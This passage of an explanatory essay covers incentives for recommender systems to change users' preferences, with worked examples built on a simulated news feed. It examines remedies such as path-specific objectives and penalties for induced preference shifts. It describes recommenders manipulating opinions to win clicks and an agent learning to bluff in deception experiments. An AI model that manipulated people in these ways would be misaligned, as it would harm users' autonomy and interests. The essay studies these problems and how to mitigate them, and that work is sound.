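The recommender can now gain by changing users so that their updated models predict more clicks. To prevent this, it could score its whole plan with the current model of the user and ignore future updates, like the agent that ignores later changes to its reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as the most promising remedy for reward tampering, but they don't think it is a quick fix. The company would still have to decide which changes in the user to include in future updates.

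That decision arises as soon as the company fits its first model. Suppose it introduces the redesign after running the old click-maximising feed for a year, and 80 of every 100 users who began with mild opinions now have strong ones. A model fitted to their current preferences predicts a click probability of 0.70 for provocative posts and 0.60 for neutral ones, so the new recommender keeps showing them provocative posts. The "original user" in the diagram is then someone whose preferences the old recommender has already shaped.

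Carroll and colleagues call a related problem "reward lock-in". In their conspiracy example, suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, but would lose interest if it stopped showing him conspiracy content. A recommender that always scores posts by those first preferences will keep showing it to him, so he never gets the chance to change. They describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot whose user at first approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. By the path test, the system has no incentive to control the later preferences in either case, because the reward doesn't depend on them.

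A company could try to accept only the changes in opinion that its feed didn't cause. In the running example, 10 of the 80 users would have developed strong opinions under neutral posts too, while the other 70 changed because of the provocative posts. All 80 now click at the same rates, so to tell the two groups apart, the company would have to estimate what each user's opinion would have been under neutral posts.

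## Can an agent be trained to ignore what it gains by changing preferences?

A predictor that treats every post as the first one a user sees ignores changes of opinion, but it also ignores boredom and the wish to see how a story continues. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more selective method. The designer names the parts of the world that the agent mustn't use as a means to an end. Training then counts everything an action achieves except what it achieves through those parts. A recommender trained this way would get credit for finding posts that suit a user, but not for clicks it gained by changing the user's opinion.

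### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be both.

A state can be subtle because nobody has an acceptable ranking of its values, or because we don't trust the designers to specify the ranking correctly. Sometimes the designers can't enforce the reward they want, since an agent that rewrites its reward function can delete the penalty for doing so. Sometimes the law forbids influencing the state, as when a trading program would profit by moving the price of an asset. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as we ask judges to apply the law without regard to political consequences. Leaving the state out of the reward function doesn't solve these problems,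 because the state can still affect the reward. For example, a reward that counts only clicks still depends on users' opinions, since those affect what they click.

The method also needs the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a program that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their code, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop a saboteur. Their method removes the agent's reason for sabotage and relies on the state itself to withstand accidents. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when others try to sway them in different directions.

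### The objective

The formal version splits the state of a reinforcement learning environment into a delicate part, Zₜ, and a robust part, Sₜ. In a feed, Zₜ could be the user's opinions and Sₜ the record of what the user has seen and clicked on. The action and both parts of the current state can affect both parts of the next one, and the reward can depend on all of them. An action can therefore earn reward through the delicate state directly or by way of the robust state:

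A₀ → Z₁ → R₁

A₀ → S₁ → Z₂ → R₂

A path-specific objective scores an action a by the expected value of

U_{π, a, Z_ā}.

This is the total reward if the agent takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards, while the delicate state takes the values it would have had after a default action ā. It uses a nested counterfactual, like the definition of an instrumental control incentive, so it combines two worlds.

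To prove that no incentive on the delicate state remains, we delete the arrows from actions and robust states to the next delicate state, from the current step onward. The delicate state now depends only on its own past and on noise, so no directed path leads to it from the current action. By the path test, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. Farquhar and colleagues then show that putting Z_ā into the original model gives the same rewards as this trimmed diagram. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective is therefore optimal for the trimmed diagram, so we should use that diagram to identify its incentives.

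The arrows *out of* the delicate state stay in place, so opinions can still affect clicks and the record of clicks. Some remedies for reward tampering don't allow this, which is why Kasirzadeh and Evans thought they would fail for recommenders. A path-specific objective avoids that objection, but it requires someone to work out what the user's opinions would have been.

### Training step by step

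1. Mark the delicate variables and choose a default action, or a default policy for a longer process.
2. Simulate the delicate state under the default.
3. Simulate the candidate action with the same noise, but use the delicate state from step 2 wherever the real one would appear.
4. Add up the reward, and adjust the policy towards actions that score well.

Suppose the two ten-sided dice from the running example show 5 and 6. The default is neutral posts, the candidate is provocative posts, and the user starts with a mild opinion. Provocative posts would make this user's opinion strong, since that happens when the first die shows 1 to 8. Neutral posts would leave it mild, so we use "mild" to work out whether the user clicks on the provocative posts. A user with a mild opinion clicks on them only if the second die shows 3 or less, so we count no click. The real user would have clicked, because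 a strong opinion raises the limit to 7, but the recommender gets no credit for a click that comes from the change of opinion.

If the second die had shown 2, the user would have clicked with either opinion, and the click would have counted. Averaged over all rolls, provocative posts score 0.34, the same figure as in the earlier test for an incentive to control opinion. Neutral posts score 0.42, so the recommender shows those.

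### The choice of default

That result depends on using neutral posts as the default. If z is the chance of a strong opinion under the default, neutral posts score 0.40 + 0.20z and provocative posts score 0.30 + 0.40z, so provocative posts score higher whenever z is above 0.5.

| Default for a mild user | z | Neutral score | Provocative score | Posts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion stays as it is | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Neutral |
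| Neutral posts | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.34 | Neutral |
| Either batch, by coin toss | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 | Neutral |
| Provocative posts | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.62 | Provocative |

The proof covers every row of the table. With provocative posts as the default, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, yet it shows every mild user provocative posts, and 80% of those users develop strong opinions. An ordinary click-maximiser does exactly the same. A company could easily get this result by using its existing click-maximising feed as the default.

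The default matters so much because it determines which kind of person the recommender caters to. Provocative posts get more clicks than neutral posts from people with strong opinions and fewer from people with mild ones. The default also affects how much provocative posts gain by changing opinions. They beat neutral posts by 0.20 in total. With neutral posts as the default, changing opinions contributes 0.28 and everything else contributes −0.08. With provocative posts as the default, the contributions are 0.14 and 0.06.

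Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose a value for the delicate state. The most principled is a policy baseline, which simulates how the state would develop under a trustworthy policy. If that is too hard, designers can use a state baseline, a rule for how the state tends to change by itself. They can also fix the state at its current value, which works if they can record it and don't expect it to change much. The chosen value must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action, or the action will again affect the agent's reward through the delicate state.

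The default also shouldn't depend on the agent's current policy, because the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply. In the feed example, suppose the default is the recommender's current policy, which provokes mild users with probability p. Then z = 0.1 + 0.7p, which is above 0.5 when p is above about 0.57. With the same objective, the recommender learns to provoke everyone if it starts above that level and no one if it starts below it.

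Carey describes the default for a feed as "inert posts", content that doesn't change the user's preferences. I doubt such a default is available in practice, since a feed has to show something and anything it shows may change the user's preferences a little.

### Why experiments aren't enough

For a single step, a company could estimate these scores from a randomised experiment. To calculate the 0.34 score, it needs to know how often neutral posts lead to a strong opinion, and how often users with each opinion click on provocative posts. It can measure these rates if no hidden factor affects both opinions and clicks.

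With more than one step, experiments of any size generally can't determine the answer. Suppose the first posts lead some users to follow a new account. Users who follow it develop strong opinions, and a user clicks later only if they follow the account and have a strong opinion. In an experiment, half of the users shown neutral posts follow the account, as do half of those shown provocative posts.

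We want to score provocative posts with neutral posts as the default. A click counts only if the user would follow the account after provocative posts and would have had a strong opinion after neutral posts, which means the user would follow it in both cases. The score is 0.5 if the same half of users would follow it either way, and 0 if one half would follow it only after provocative posts and the other half only after neutral posts. We can't learn from the experiment which is true, because each user sees only one kind of post.

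Following the account affects clicks both directly and through opinion, but the objective includes only one of these effects. To observe that effect alone, we would need the same person to both follow the account and not follow it. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when a variable has this double role. In the general diagram, the robust state after the first action is such a variable.

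A simulator avoids the problem because we can run it twice with the same noise. Without one, designers must assume how a person's responses in different worlds are related, or accept a range of possible scores. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a poor estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. But a poor estimate has the same effect as a badly chosen default. If the simulator wrongly put the chance of a strong opinion after neutral posts at 0.6 instead of 0.1, provocative posts would score higher, at 0.54 to 0.52.

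### When two variables always change together

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Gorman criticised the proposal to reward predicted clicks and identified a related problem in *Counterfactual control incentives*. Their example is a mobile game that matches new players with opponents and earns money when players buy weapons. A beginner who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive weapon may think the weapon was why they lost. To remove the incentive to mislead players like this, the designers predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons hadn't changed.

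This works if the expensive weapon is a sword no better than a cheaper sword. Players with their original opinion see no reason to pay more, so the program predicts that they will buy the cheaper sword after either match. But it can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace, because losing to a mace both changes the player's opinion and teaches the player how to use one. In the data, the players who overrate maces are always the same ones who have learned to use them, so opinion and skill explain the purchases equally well. If the program learns to predict purchases from skill, restoring the original opinion doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching beginners against players with maces.

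More data may not help much, because only unusual players help distinguish the two explanations. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger but buys the mace because it looks good. A program that relied on such players would treat everyone based on how a few eccentrics behave. In the feed, the corresponding users are the 20% who keep a mild opinion after provocative posts. They might not read the posts carefully, and in that case we can learn little from their clicks about how a typical mild user would respond.

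In a reply to the post, one of the researchers who proposed the redesign agreed that an agent without an incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. I think he is right about the mace, because the program still does what a manipulative program would do even though the diagram has no path from opinion to predicted purchases.

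### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their objective in a small puzzle, in which an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route always works but gives a reward of only 1. The short route gives a reward of 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can take it only by pushing them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the objective fixes it at its current value.

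| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with a penalty of 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short route | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long route | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long route unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent is never given the penalty. It takes the long route because the short route is worth nothing when the person's position is held fixed. In the last row, the agent sometimes barges by accident, in about 5% of episodes if we work backwards from the two averages. It then takes the short route because the person is already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, and here it probably is. But a recommender that worked the same way would treat a user it had accidentally provoked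 as someone with a strong opinion, and keep showing them provocative posts.

The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and every ten steps the best networks replaced the worst. The path-specific objective changed the score used for this selection. One version fixed interests at their starting values, another simulated them under random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

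Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the change in users' interests by the end of training. Random recommendations worked slightly better than the other defaults. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Context swapping, the earlier remedy, at first slowed the change in users' interests because it slowed learning. But it eventually made the networks more accurate, and interests then changed more than they did without swapping.

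This partly clarifies how much of the change in interests came from the incentive, which was unclear from the earlier results. Removing the incentive reduced the change without making the recommender less effective, so the incentive probably caused part of it. It didn't cause all of it, since interests drifted even when a recommender picked articles at random. Accurate recommendations made them drift faster because users saw their favourite topics more often.

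### Earlier remedies as special cases

Many of the remedies discussed so far also replace a delicate variable with a value the agent can't affect. Farquhar and colleagues describe them as versions of the same method:

| Remedy | Delicate state | What replaces its real value |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring plans with the current reward function | Reward function | Its current value |
| Predicting the original user's clicks | User's opinions | Their original value |
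| Counterfactual reward learning | Reward function | What it would have become under a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | Process that produces the ratings | Its state after a separate action drawn from the same policy |
| Context swapping | Whatever the learner might shift | The state of another copy of the environment |

Context swapping weakens the incentive to change users' preferences but doesn't remove it, because learners return to copies of the environment that they have already influenced. The copies also become less alike over time, so they no longer show what would have happened to the same users.

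Each remedy removes the agent's reason to influence something, so it is safe only if that thing can withstand unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues say that earlier work hadn't acknowledged this assumption. It is plausible for a reward function on a well-protected computer, because an agent is unlikely to rewrite the function by accident. It is harder to defend for users' preferences, which every recommendation might affect.

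### Changing preferences without an incentive

A small change to the feed's numbers is enough to defeat the method. Suppose mild users click on provocative posts 45% of the time instead of 30%. With neutral posts as the default, provocative posts now score

0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.475,

which beats 0.42. The recommender shows provocative posts to every mild user because they already like them, and 80% of those users develop strong opinions. It gets no credit for any of those changes, but the users change just as much as if it did.

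Farquhar and colleagues share the worry that the posts a user finds most interesting may also happen to radicalise them. They call for more research on such side effects and suggest that path-specific agents could help, since any influence these agents have can't come from the incentive that training removed.

Preferences can be more or less stable, and one harmful side effect is enough to show that they aren't fully stable. Showing that they are is harder, because the next policy could do harm even if every earlier one was harmless. In studies of real users, political opinions hardly changed within a session on the copy of YouTube, but some did change over seven weeks of X's algorithm, possibly as a side effect. I wouldn't rely on political opinions being stable over months of use.

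Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with "natural shifts" objectives, which evaluate a system by the preferences people would have had without it. In one of their examples, Derek wants to be a poet more than anything, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he became a poet he would hate the life and rate every further step of it at −10.

Derek would keep his ambition if the assistant left him alone, so the assistant is scored on that ambition. The best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep him one. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, but it can't give him what he originally wanted without changing them.

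A path-specific objective also gives a recommender no incentive to protect users from other people's influence. Carey considers a feed where politically motivated creators, rather than the recommender, push people towards extremism. A recommender that ignores its own effect on opinions has no incentive to suppress the creators' posts.

### Losing helpful influence

Cutting a path removes the reward for good influence as well as bad. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this in two small games. In the first, a player who is strong 90% of the time decides whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that decision chooses whether to attack. The player earns 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

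The opponent attacks only players who retreat. A player who always defends averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while one who honestly retreats when weak averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Ordinary training therefore taught the player to bluff. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the path from the player's decision to the opponent's, the player no longer gained by bluffing and learned to be honest.

In the second game, one player sees a number and sends a signal, and the other bets on the number. The first player usually earns a reward when the bet is correct, but 10% of the time it earns more if the other player bets on a particular wrong number. The first player could do well by always reporting the truth. But it can earn rewards only by influencing the other player, so the path-specific agent had nothing to learn from and performed poorly.

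Sahbane and colleagues also tried "shielding", which starts with a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with better policies that pass a test for deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. However, the test has to check every possible situation, which is easy in a toy game but may be infeasible in a larger one. It also needs a definition of deception. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where we can't define which influence is bad, but an agent that can't tell bad influence from good has to give up both. If an app that recommends mathematics lessons treated students' interest in mathematics as delicate, it would lose the reward for increasing that interest, which is one of the best things it could do.

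MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the incentive on all later states, so designers don't have to say which parts of those states are delicate or simulate what would have happened to them. But it leaves the incentive on the current step's state. A feed that chose fifty posts at once could still gain by changing the user's opinion partway through the batch, which a path-specific objective with a good default would prevent.

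### Why few systems use it

Carey wrote in 2024 that only a handful of projects had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. To apply a path-specific objective, designers need either the causal model the agent uses to predict its influence on users or good information about how users' preferences develop naturally. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users is expensive. The redesigned system may also perform worse, which gives a company little reason to pay for it.

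One hope is that more capable agents will learn causal models that designers can use. Richens and Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent must know the causal structure of its environment to perform well under a wide enough range of changes to it. Carey has two doubts about relying on this. An agent's knowledge may be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily find it. And the result covers only the effects of interventions, whereas a path-specific objective depends on a mixture of two worlds that can never occur together, so an agent could know exactly how each kind of post affects its users and still be unable to evaluate that objective.

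## Can designers measure preference changes and penalise the harmful ones?

A company could also leave the incentive in place, forecast how a new recommender would change its users, and lower the recommender's score for changes the company doesn't trust. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this before the recommender goes live. The company then has to estimate preferences that nobody can observe, and needs a standard for which changes to penalise.

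### Inferring preferences from choices

In their model, a user's preferences at step t are a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item has a list of the same length, xₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value of the item to the user, written uₜ · xₜ. The recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one, with probability

P(pick x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) × exp(β u · x).

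The number β sets how consistently users pick what they value. At β = 0, their preferences make no difference to what they pick.

The company's records contain selections and picks but no preferences. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these records as follows:

1. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step.
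2. The choice rule above turns that distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick next.
3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the actual picks.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, designers can let it choose which items to show, simulate which one the user picks, add both to the history and repeat. Averaging many simulated futures shows how preferences would probably develop.

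Estimates of preference change depend on the choice rule, because it is the only link between picks and preferences. Suppose the company in the running example knows that users with mild opinions click on provocative posts 30% of the time and users with strong opinions 70% of the time. If 62% of the users who saw provocative posts clicked, the share p with strong opinions satisfies 0.30 + 0.40p = 0.62, so p = 0.8. A company that wrongly put the rate for strong opinions at 90% would calculate p = 0.53. It would underestimate how many users had changed, even though its model matched the overall click rate exactly.

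More data on the same users can expose the mistake. If the company shows them a second provocative batch and their opinions stay the same, 41% will click both times (0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.7²), but the wrong model predicts 47%. Similarly, in simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a less accurate choice rule led to worse predictions of users' picks. A company could check those predictions without observing preferences.

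They argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. Methods exist for learning the choice rule and the preference changes together, but the standard one requires knowing the number of hidden variables and assumes that they change linearly. Assuming only the choice rule is still an improvement on the simulations by Krueger and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, who also specified by hand how preferences change.

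### How accurate were the estimates?

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained the network on three quarters of them. The network predicted preferences in the remaining quarter almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change.

The method also did nearly as well with wrong values of β, though larger errors made the estimates worse. However, the choice rule still had the right form in this test. Real users might choose quite differently, such as by clicking on whatever is at the top of the page, and the test didn't measure how well the method would work then.

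The network also forecast fairly accurately how preferences would develop if users saw a random mix of items. This was an easy case, since half of the training histories came from a recommender that showed such a mix 80% of the time. Preferences would be harder to forecast under a recommender that behaved unlike any in the training histories.

The existing recommender may also have already changed the preferences of the users in the records. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from later picks, and a third to simulate what would have happened from there under another recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

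In the feed, the method could estimate how many of the users an old recommender had provoked would have developed strong opinions even if they had seen neutral posts. But it couldn't identify which ones, because it starts from each user's initial opinion, which was the same for all of them.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list a few ways for preferences to develop that they somewhat trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat large departures from these as suspect. This avoids having to define a harmful change, but the list is bound to be incomplete, so the method will also penalise some harmless or good changes.

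They use two baselines. One keeps the user's initial preferences fixed. The other, "natural preference shifts", is how preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations. Ideally, the second baseline would be the preferences of someone who could look through all the available content and decide freely what to take in. Random recommendations stand in for this because they at least stop the recommender from steering the user.

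To measure how far a recommender's users depart from a baseline, they use

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where xₜ is the item the user picked, uₜ is the user's actual preferences and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences from the baseline. D is therefore the extra value that the user places on these items because their preferences developed differently. Training subtracts D, multiplied by a penalty weight, from the recommender's reward.

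### Results of the penalty

The simulated users drift towards preferences that would let them enjoy what they expect to see, and they expect future selections to look like the current one. The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle. Users start near 130° and drift towards 80° if they see random items. Users near 270° choose most consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, and it can move users there by showing them the right items.

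The researchers compared a myopic recommender (γ = 0) with one that planned ahead (γ = 0.99), each trained with and without the penalty. They then scored the items that users picked by three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
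| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but by moving users to a narrow range of preferences far from where they started. Judged by the users' original preferences, what they later chose had almost no value. On the sum of the three scores, this recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than the penalised recommender that planned ahead.

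These percentages overstate the penalised recommender's success, because it was trained to maximise the sum. Its users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to both baselines, which is better evidence of success. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that most companies would notice.

All the scores in the table rely on the true rules of preference change, which a real company wouldn't have. When the researchers trained the recommenders on the learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked. The penalised recommender had a true score of 15.52 and an estimated score of 15.15 under the learned model, while the unpenalised one had a true score of 3.36 and an estimated score of 7.17. The estimates put the two in the right order but made the worse one look much better than it was, perhaps because it pushed users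 further from anything in the records. A company that approved every recommender with an estimated score above some fixed threshold could therefore approve one whose true score was below it.

Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences, which may not be true of every real platform. They infer preferences from a user's momentary choices, so someone who clicks on gossip every evening and wishes they didn't would appear to prefer gossip.

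### The penalty in the news feed

To apply the distance to the feed, we can use neutral posts as the safe baseline and the chance of a click as the value of a batch of posts. The distance is then 0 for neutral posts and 0.62 − 0.34 = 0.28 for provocative posts, which is the part of their click chance that comes from changing a mild user's opinion.

With a penalty weight ν, provocative posts score 0.62 − 0.28ν and neutral posts still score 0.42. Neutral posts win when ν is above about 0.71. At ν = 1, provocative posts score 0.34, the same as under the path-specific objective. The reason is that the penalised score equals

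(1 − ν) × (clicks with the actual opinion) + ν × (clicks with the safe opinion).

At ν = 1 the actual opinion drops out, so penalising its effect in full is the same as removing the incentive. A smaller weight removes only part of the incentive.

The objective in the experiments was a little different, since it gave equal weight to current preferences, initial preferences and preferences under random items. This amounts to a penalty weight of one third on each baseline. In the feed, the initial opinion is mild, and random posts (a coin toss between the two batches) leave 45% of mild users with strong opinions:

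| Opinion used to score the posts | Neutral posts | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual later opinion | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Original opinion | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Opinion after random posts | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Sum | 1.31 | 1.40 |

So with these weights the recommender would still provoke every mild user. It would stop only if each penalty had a weight above 0.39. The random baseline is part of the problem, because half of the random posts are provocative. On a real platform, a random sample of posts also reflects what people there have learned to post, and it's hard to see why the sample's effects on readers should count as natural.

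The formula can also be negative, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense. For neutral posts and the random baseline it comes to 0.42 − 0.49 = −0.07, which makes the "penalty" a small bonus. In the version of the feed where clicks depend only on the posts, provocative posts still give 80% of mild users strong opinions, but D is zero for both batches, so no penalty weight would prevent this.

Carroll and colleagues note that other formulas could replace theirs. A company could penalise the difference in opinion itself, which averages 0.7 between provocative and neutral posts. A weight of 0.29 would be enough to make neutral posts win in both versions of the feed. But if clicks don't depend on opinions, the company can't infer opinions from clicks and would have to survey its users.

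Penalties can in principle prevent preference changes that removing the incentive can't. In the variant where mild users already click on provocative posts 45% of the time, a path-specific recommender provokes everyone as a side effect. With a penalty of weight ν, provocative posts score 0.65 − 0.175ν, so a weight above 1.31 would prevent this. But any weight above 1 makes clicks from users as they actually are count against the recommender, which could then gain by showing them things they don't like.

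### Whose evaluation should count?

Choosing a baseline means deciding which version of a person to trust. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues studied this decision by assuming away the measurement problem. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, contains a state of the world, s, and a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how a person evaluates things. An action a changes both, with probabilities

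T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, including steps the person experienced in a different state. We can therefore evaluate Bob's later life using the reward function he had before he became a conspiracy theorist. Every version of Bob provides such an evaluation, but the model doesn't specify which one should guide the system. Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to all the versions that could arise.

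They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for improving on that, and can still cause harmful changes |
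| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but preferences must develop as they would without the system | Rules out helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version that could arise | Often permits only inaction |

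Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, short for "Pareto unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. A mathematics course would qualify if students valued the lessons both before and after they came to enjoy the subject. But a single possible version of the person can veto a policy by objecting to it. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is very cautious, and suggest that if only inaction qualifies, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

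The penalised recommender from 2022 adds together three of these objectives: real-time, initial and natural shifts reward. In the conspiracy example, Bob scores conspiracy recommendations at −100 before his preferences change and 100 afterwards. He scores being left alone at 10 before the change and −100 after it. Starting with the original Bob, ten steps of conspiracy recommendations earn a combined score of −1,200, while ten steps of leaving him alone earn 300, so the system leaves him alone.

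In the earlier lock-in case, where Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, continuing to recommend conspiracies earns 1,200 and stopping earns −1,020. The system keeps recommending them because both his initial and current preferences favour them. Combining objectives protects people the system hasn't yet changed, but it can still lock in the preferences of people whom an earlier system changed.

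### Two cases with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula of this kind can be right in general. Their main example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exercise gives her energy, and she then scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

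These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two problems have the same mathematical structure. Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone. An objective that uses only the structure has to treat both cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong. Of the objectives in the table, initial reward protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch, while final reward does the opposite.

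A critic could reply that a fuller model would include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues agree that the example depends partly on this omission, but doubt that designers could identify and measure everything relevant. That doubt seems right for a general-purpose feed, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics. An exercise app has a much narrower range of effects, so its designers could reasonably make the judgement themselves.

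### What makes a change legitimate?

Philosophers have proposed several standards that use more than the scores alone. One is to ask what an idealised version of the person would want. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) uses the judgement of someone fully informed, impartial and calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. As Carroll and colleagues point out, nobody can be put in such a state and questioned. A designer would have to guess the answer, and two designers with different politics might guess differently about the same news reader.

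Another standard uses the person's preferences about their own preferences. Harry Frankfurt distinguished in 1971 between wanting something and wanting that desire to govern one's actions. Even on the couch, Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, whereas Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express this directly, because its reward functions don't score the change from one set of preferences to another. They suggest extending it to include such scores. But a recommender may be able to influence these higher-order preferences as well, so designers would again have to decide which version to trust.

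Derek Parfit's work suggests that there may be no general answer to which of a person's conflicting preferences to respect. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a poet who would hate the life he longs for, and neither the ambition nor the later misery obviously deserves priority. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people regularly help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

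All these standards are meant to protect people from influence, or at least to justify it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to traditions that regard some influence as a duty. Aristotle thought that moral education should shape people's desires through habit. Feminist and critical race scholars have argued that we can't take preferences formed under inequality at face value. Public health campaigns try to change smokers' preferences. In such cases, leaving people as they would otherwise have been isn't neutral, and penalising departures from that baseline would discourage changes that might help them.

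### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose maximising a person's estimated well-being subject to five constraints. The system should avoid creating conflict between the person's short-term wants and their deeper values. Looking back, the person should endorse what happened. The system should limit how far and how fast it changes their preferences, and it shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

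The constraint on factual beliefs distinguishes Bob from Diana because it uses information that the scores leave out. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't affect Diana's. But the constraint wouldn't protect the news reader, who could develop a strong opinion from accurate but one-sided posts. Looking back is a weak safeguard by itself, because Kanwal and Tran judge by the person's preferences at the end, and by then Bob is content.

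The limit on influence comes closest to the 2022 penalty. It compares the average preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ under the system], E[θₜ under the baseline]).

Each Δₜ must stay below a maximum, and their sum must stay within a budget, B. In the feed, a mild opinion has the value 0 and a strong one has the value 1. The average is 0.8 after provocative posts and 0.1 after neutral posts, so Δ is 0.7. With a budget of 0.35, the recommender could provoke half of the mild users. A budget limits total influence but doesn't distinguish good influence from bad.

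Comparing averages can also hide large changes. Suppose opinions run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a recommender pushes half of its moderate users to each extreme. The average stays at 0, so the recommender has used none of its budget despite polarising all of them. Measuring the size of each user's change and then averaging would avoid this.

Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's, which makes more sense than comparing it with no teaching. They present the framework as a sketch, without experiments, and leave the baselines, distances and budgets for others to choose.

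Whoever enforces a budget also has to separate the system's influence from everything else that changes people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates users whose values change for four reasons, only one of which is their personal AI assistant. In a simulation, researchers can switch off the assistant's influence and see how values change without it. A company would need a control group, and users in that group may still talk to users the system has influenced.

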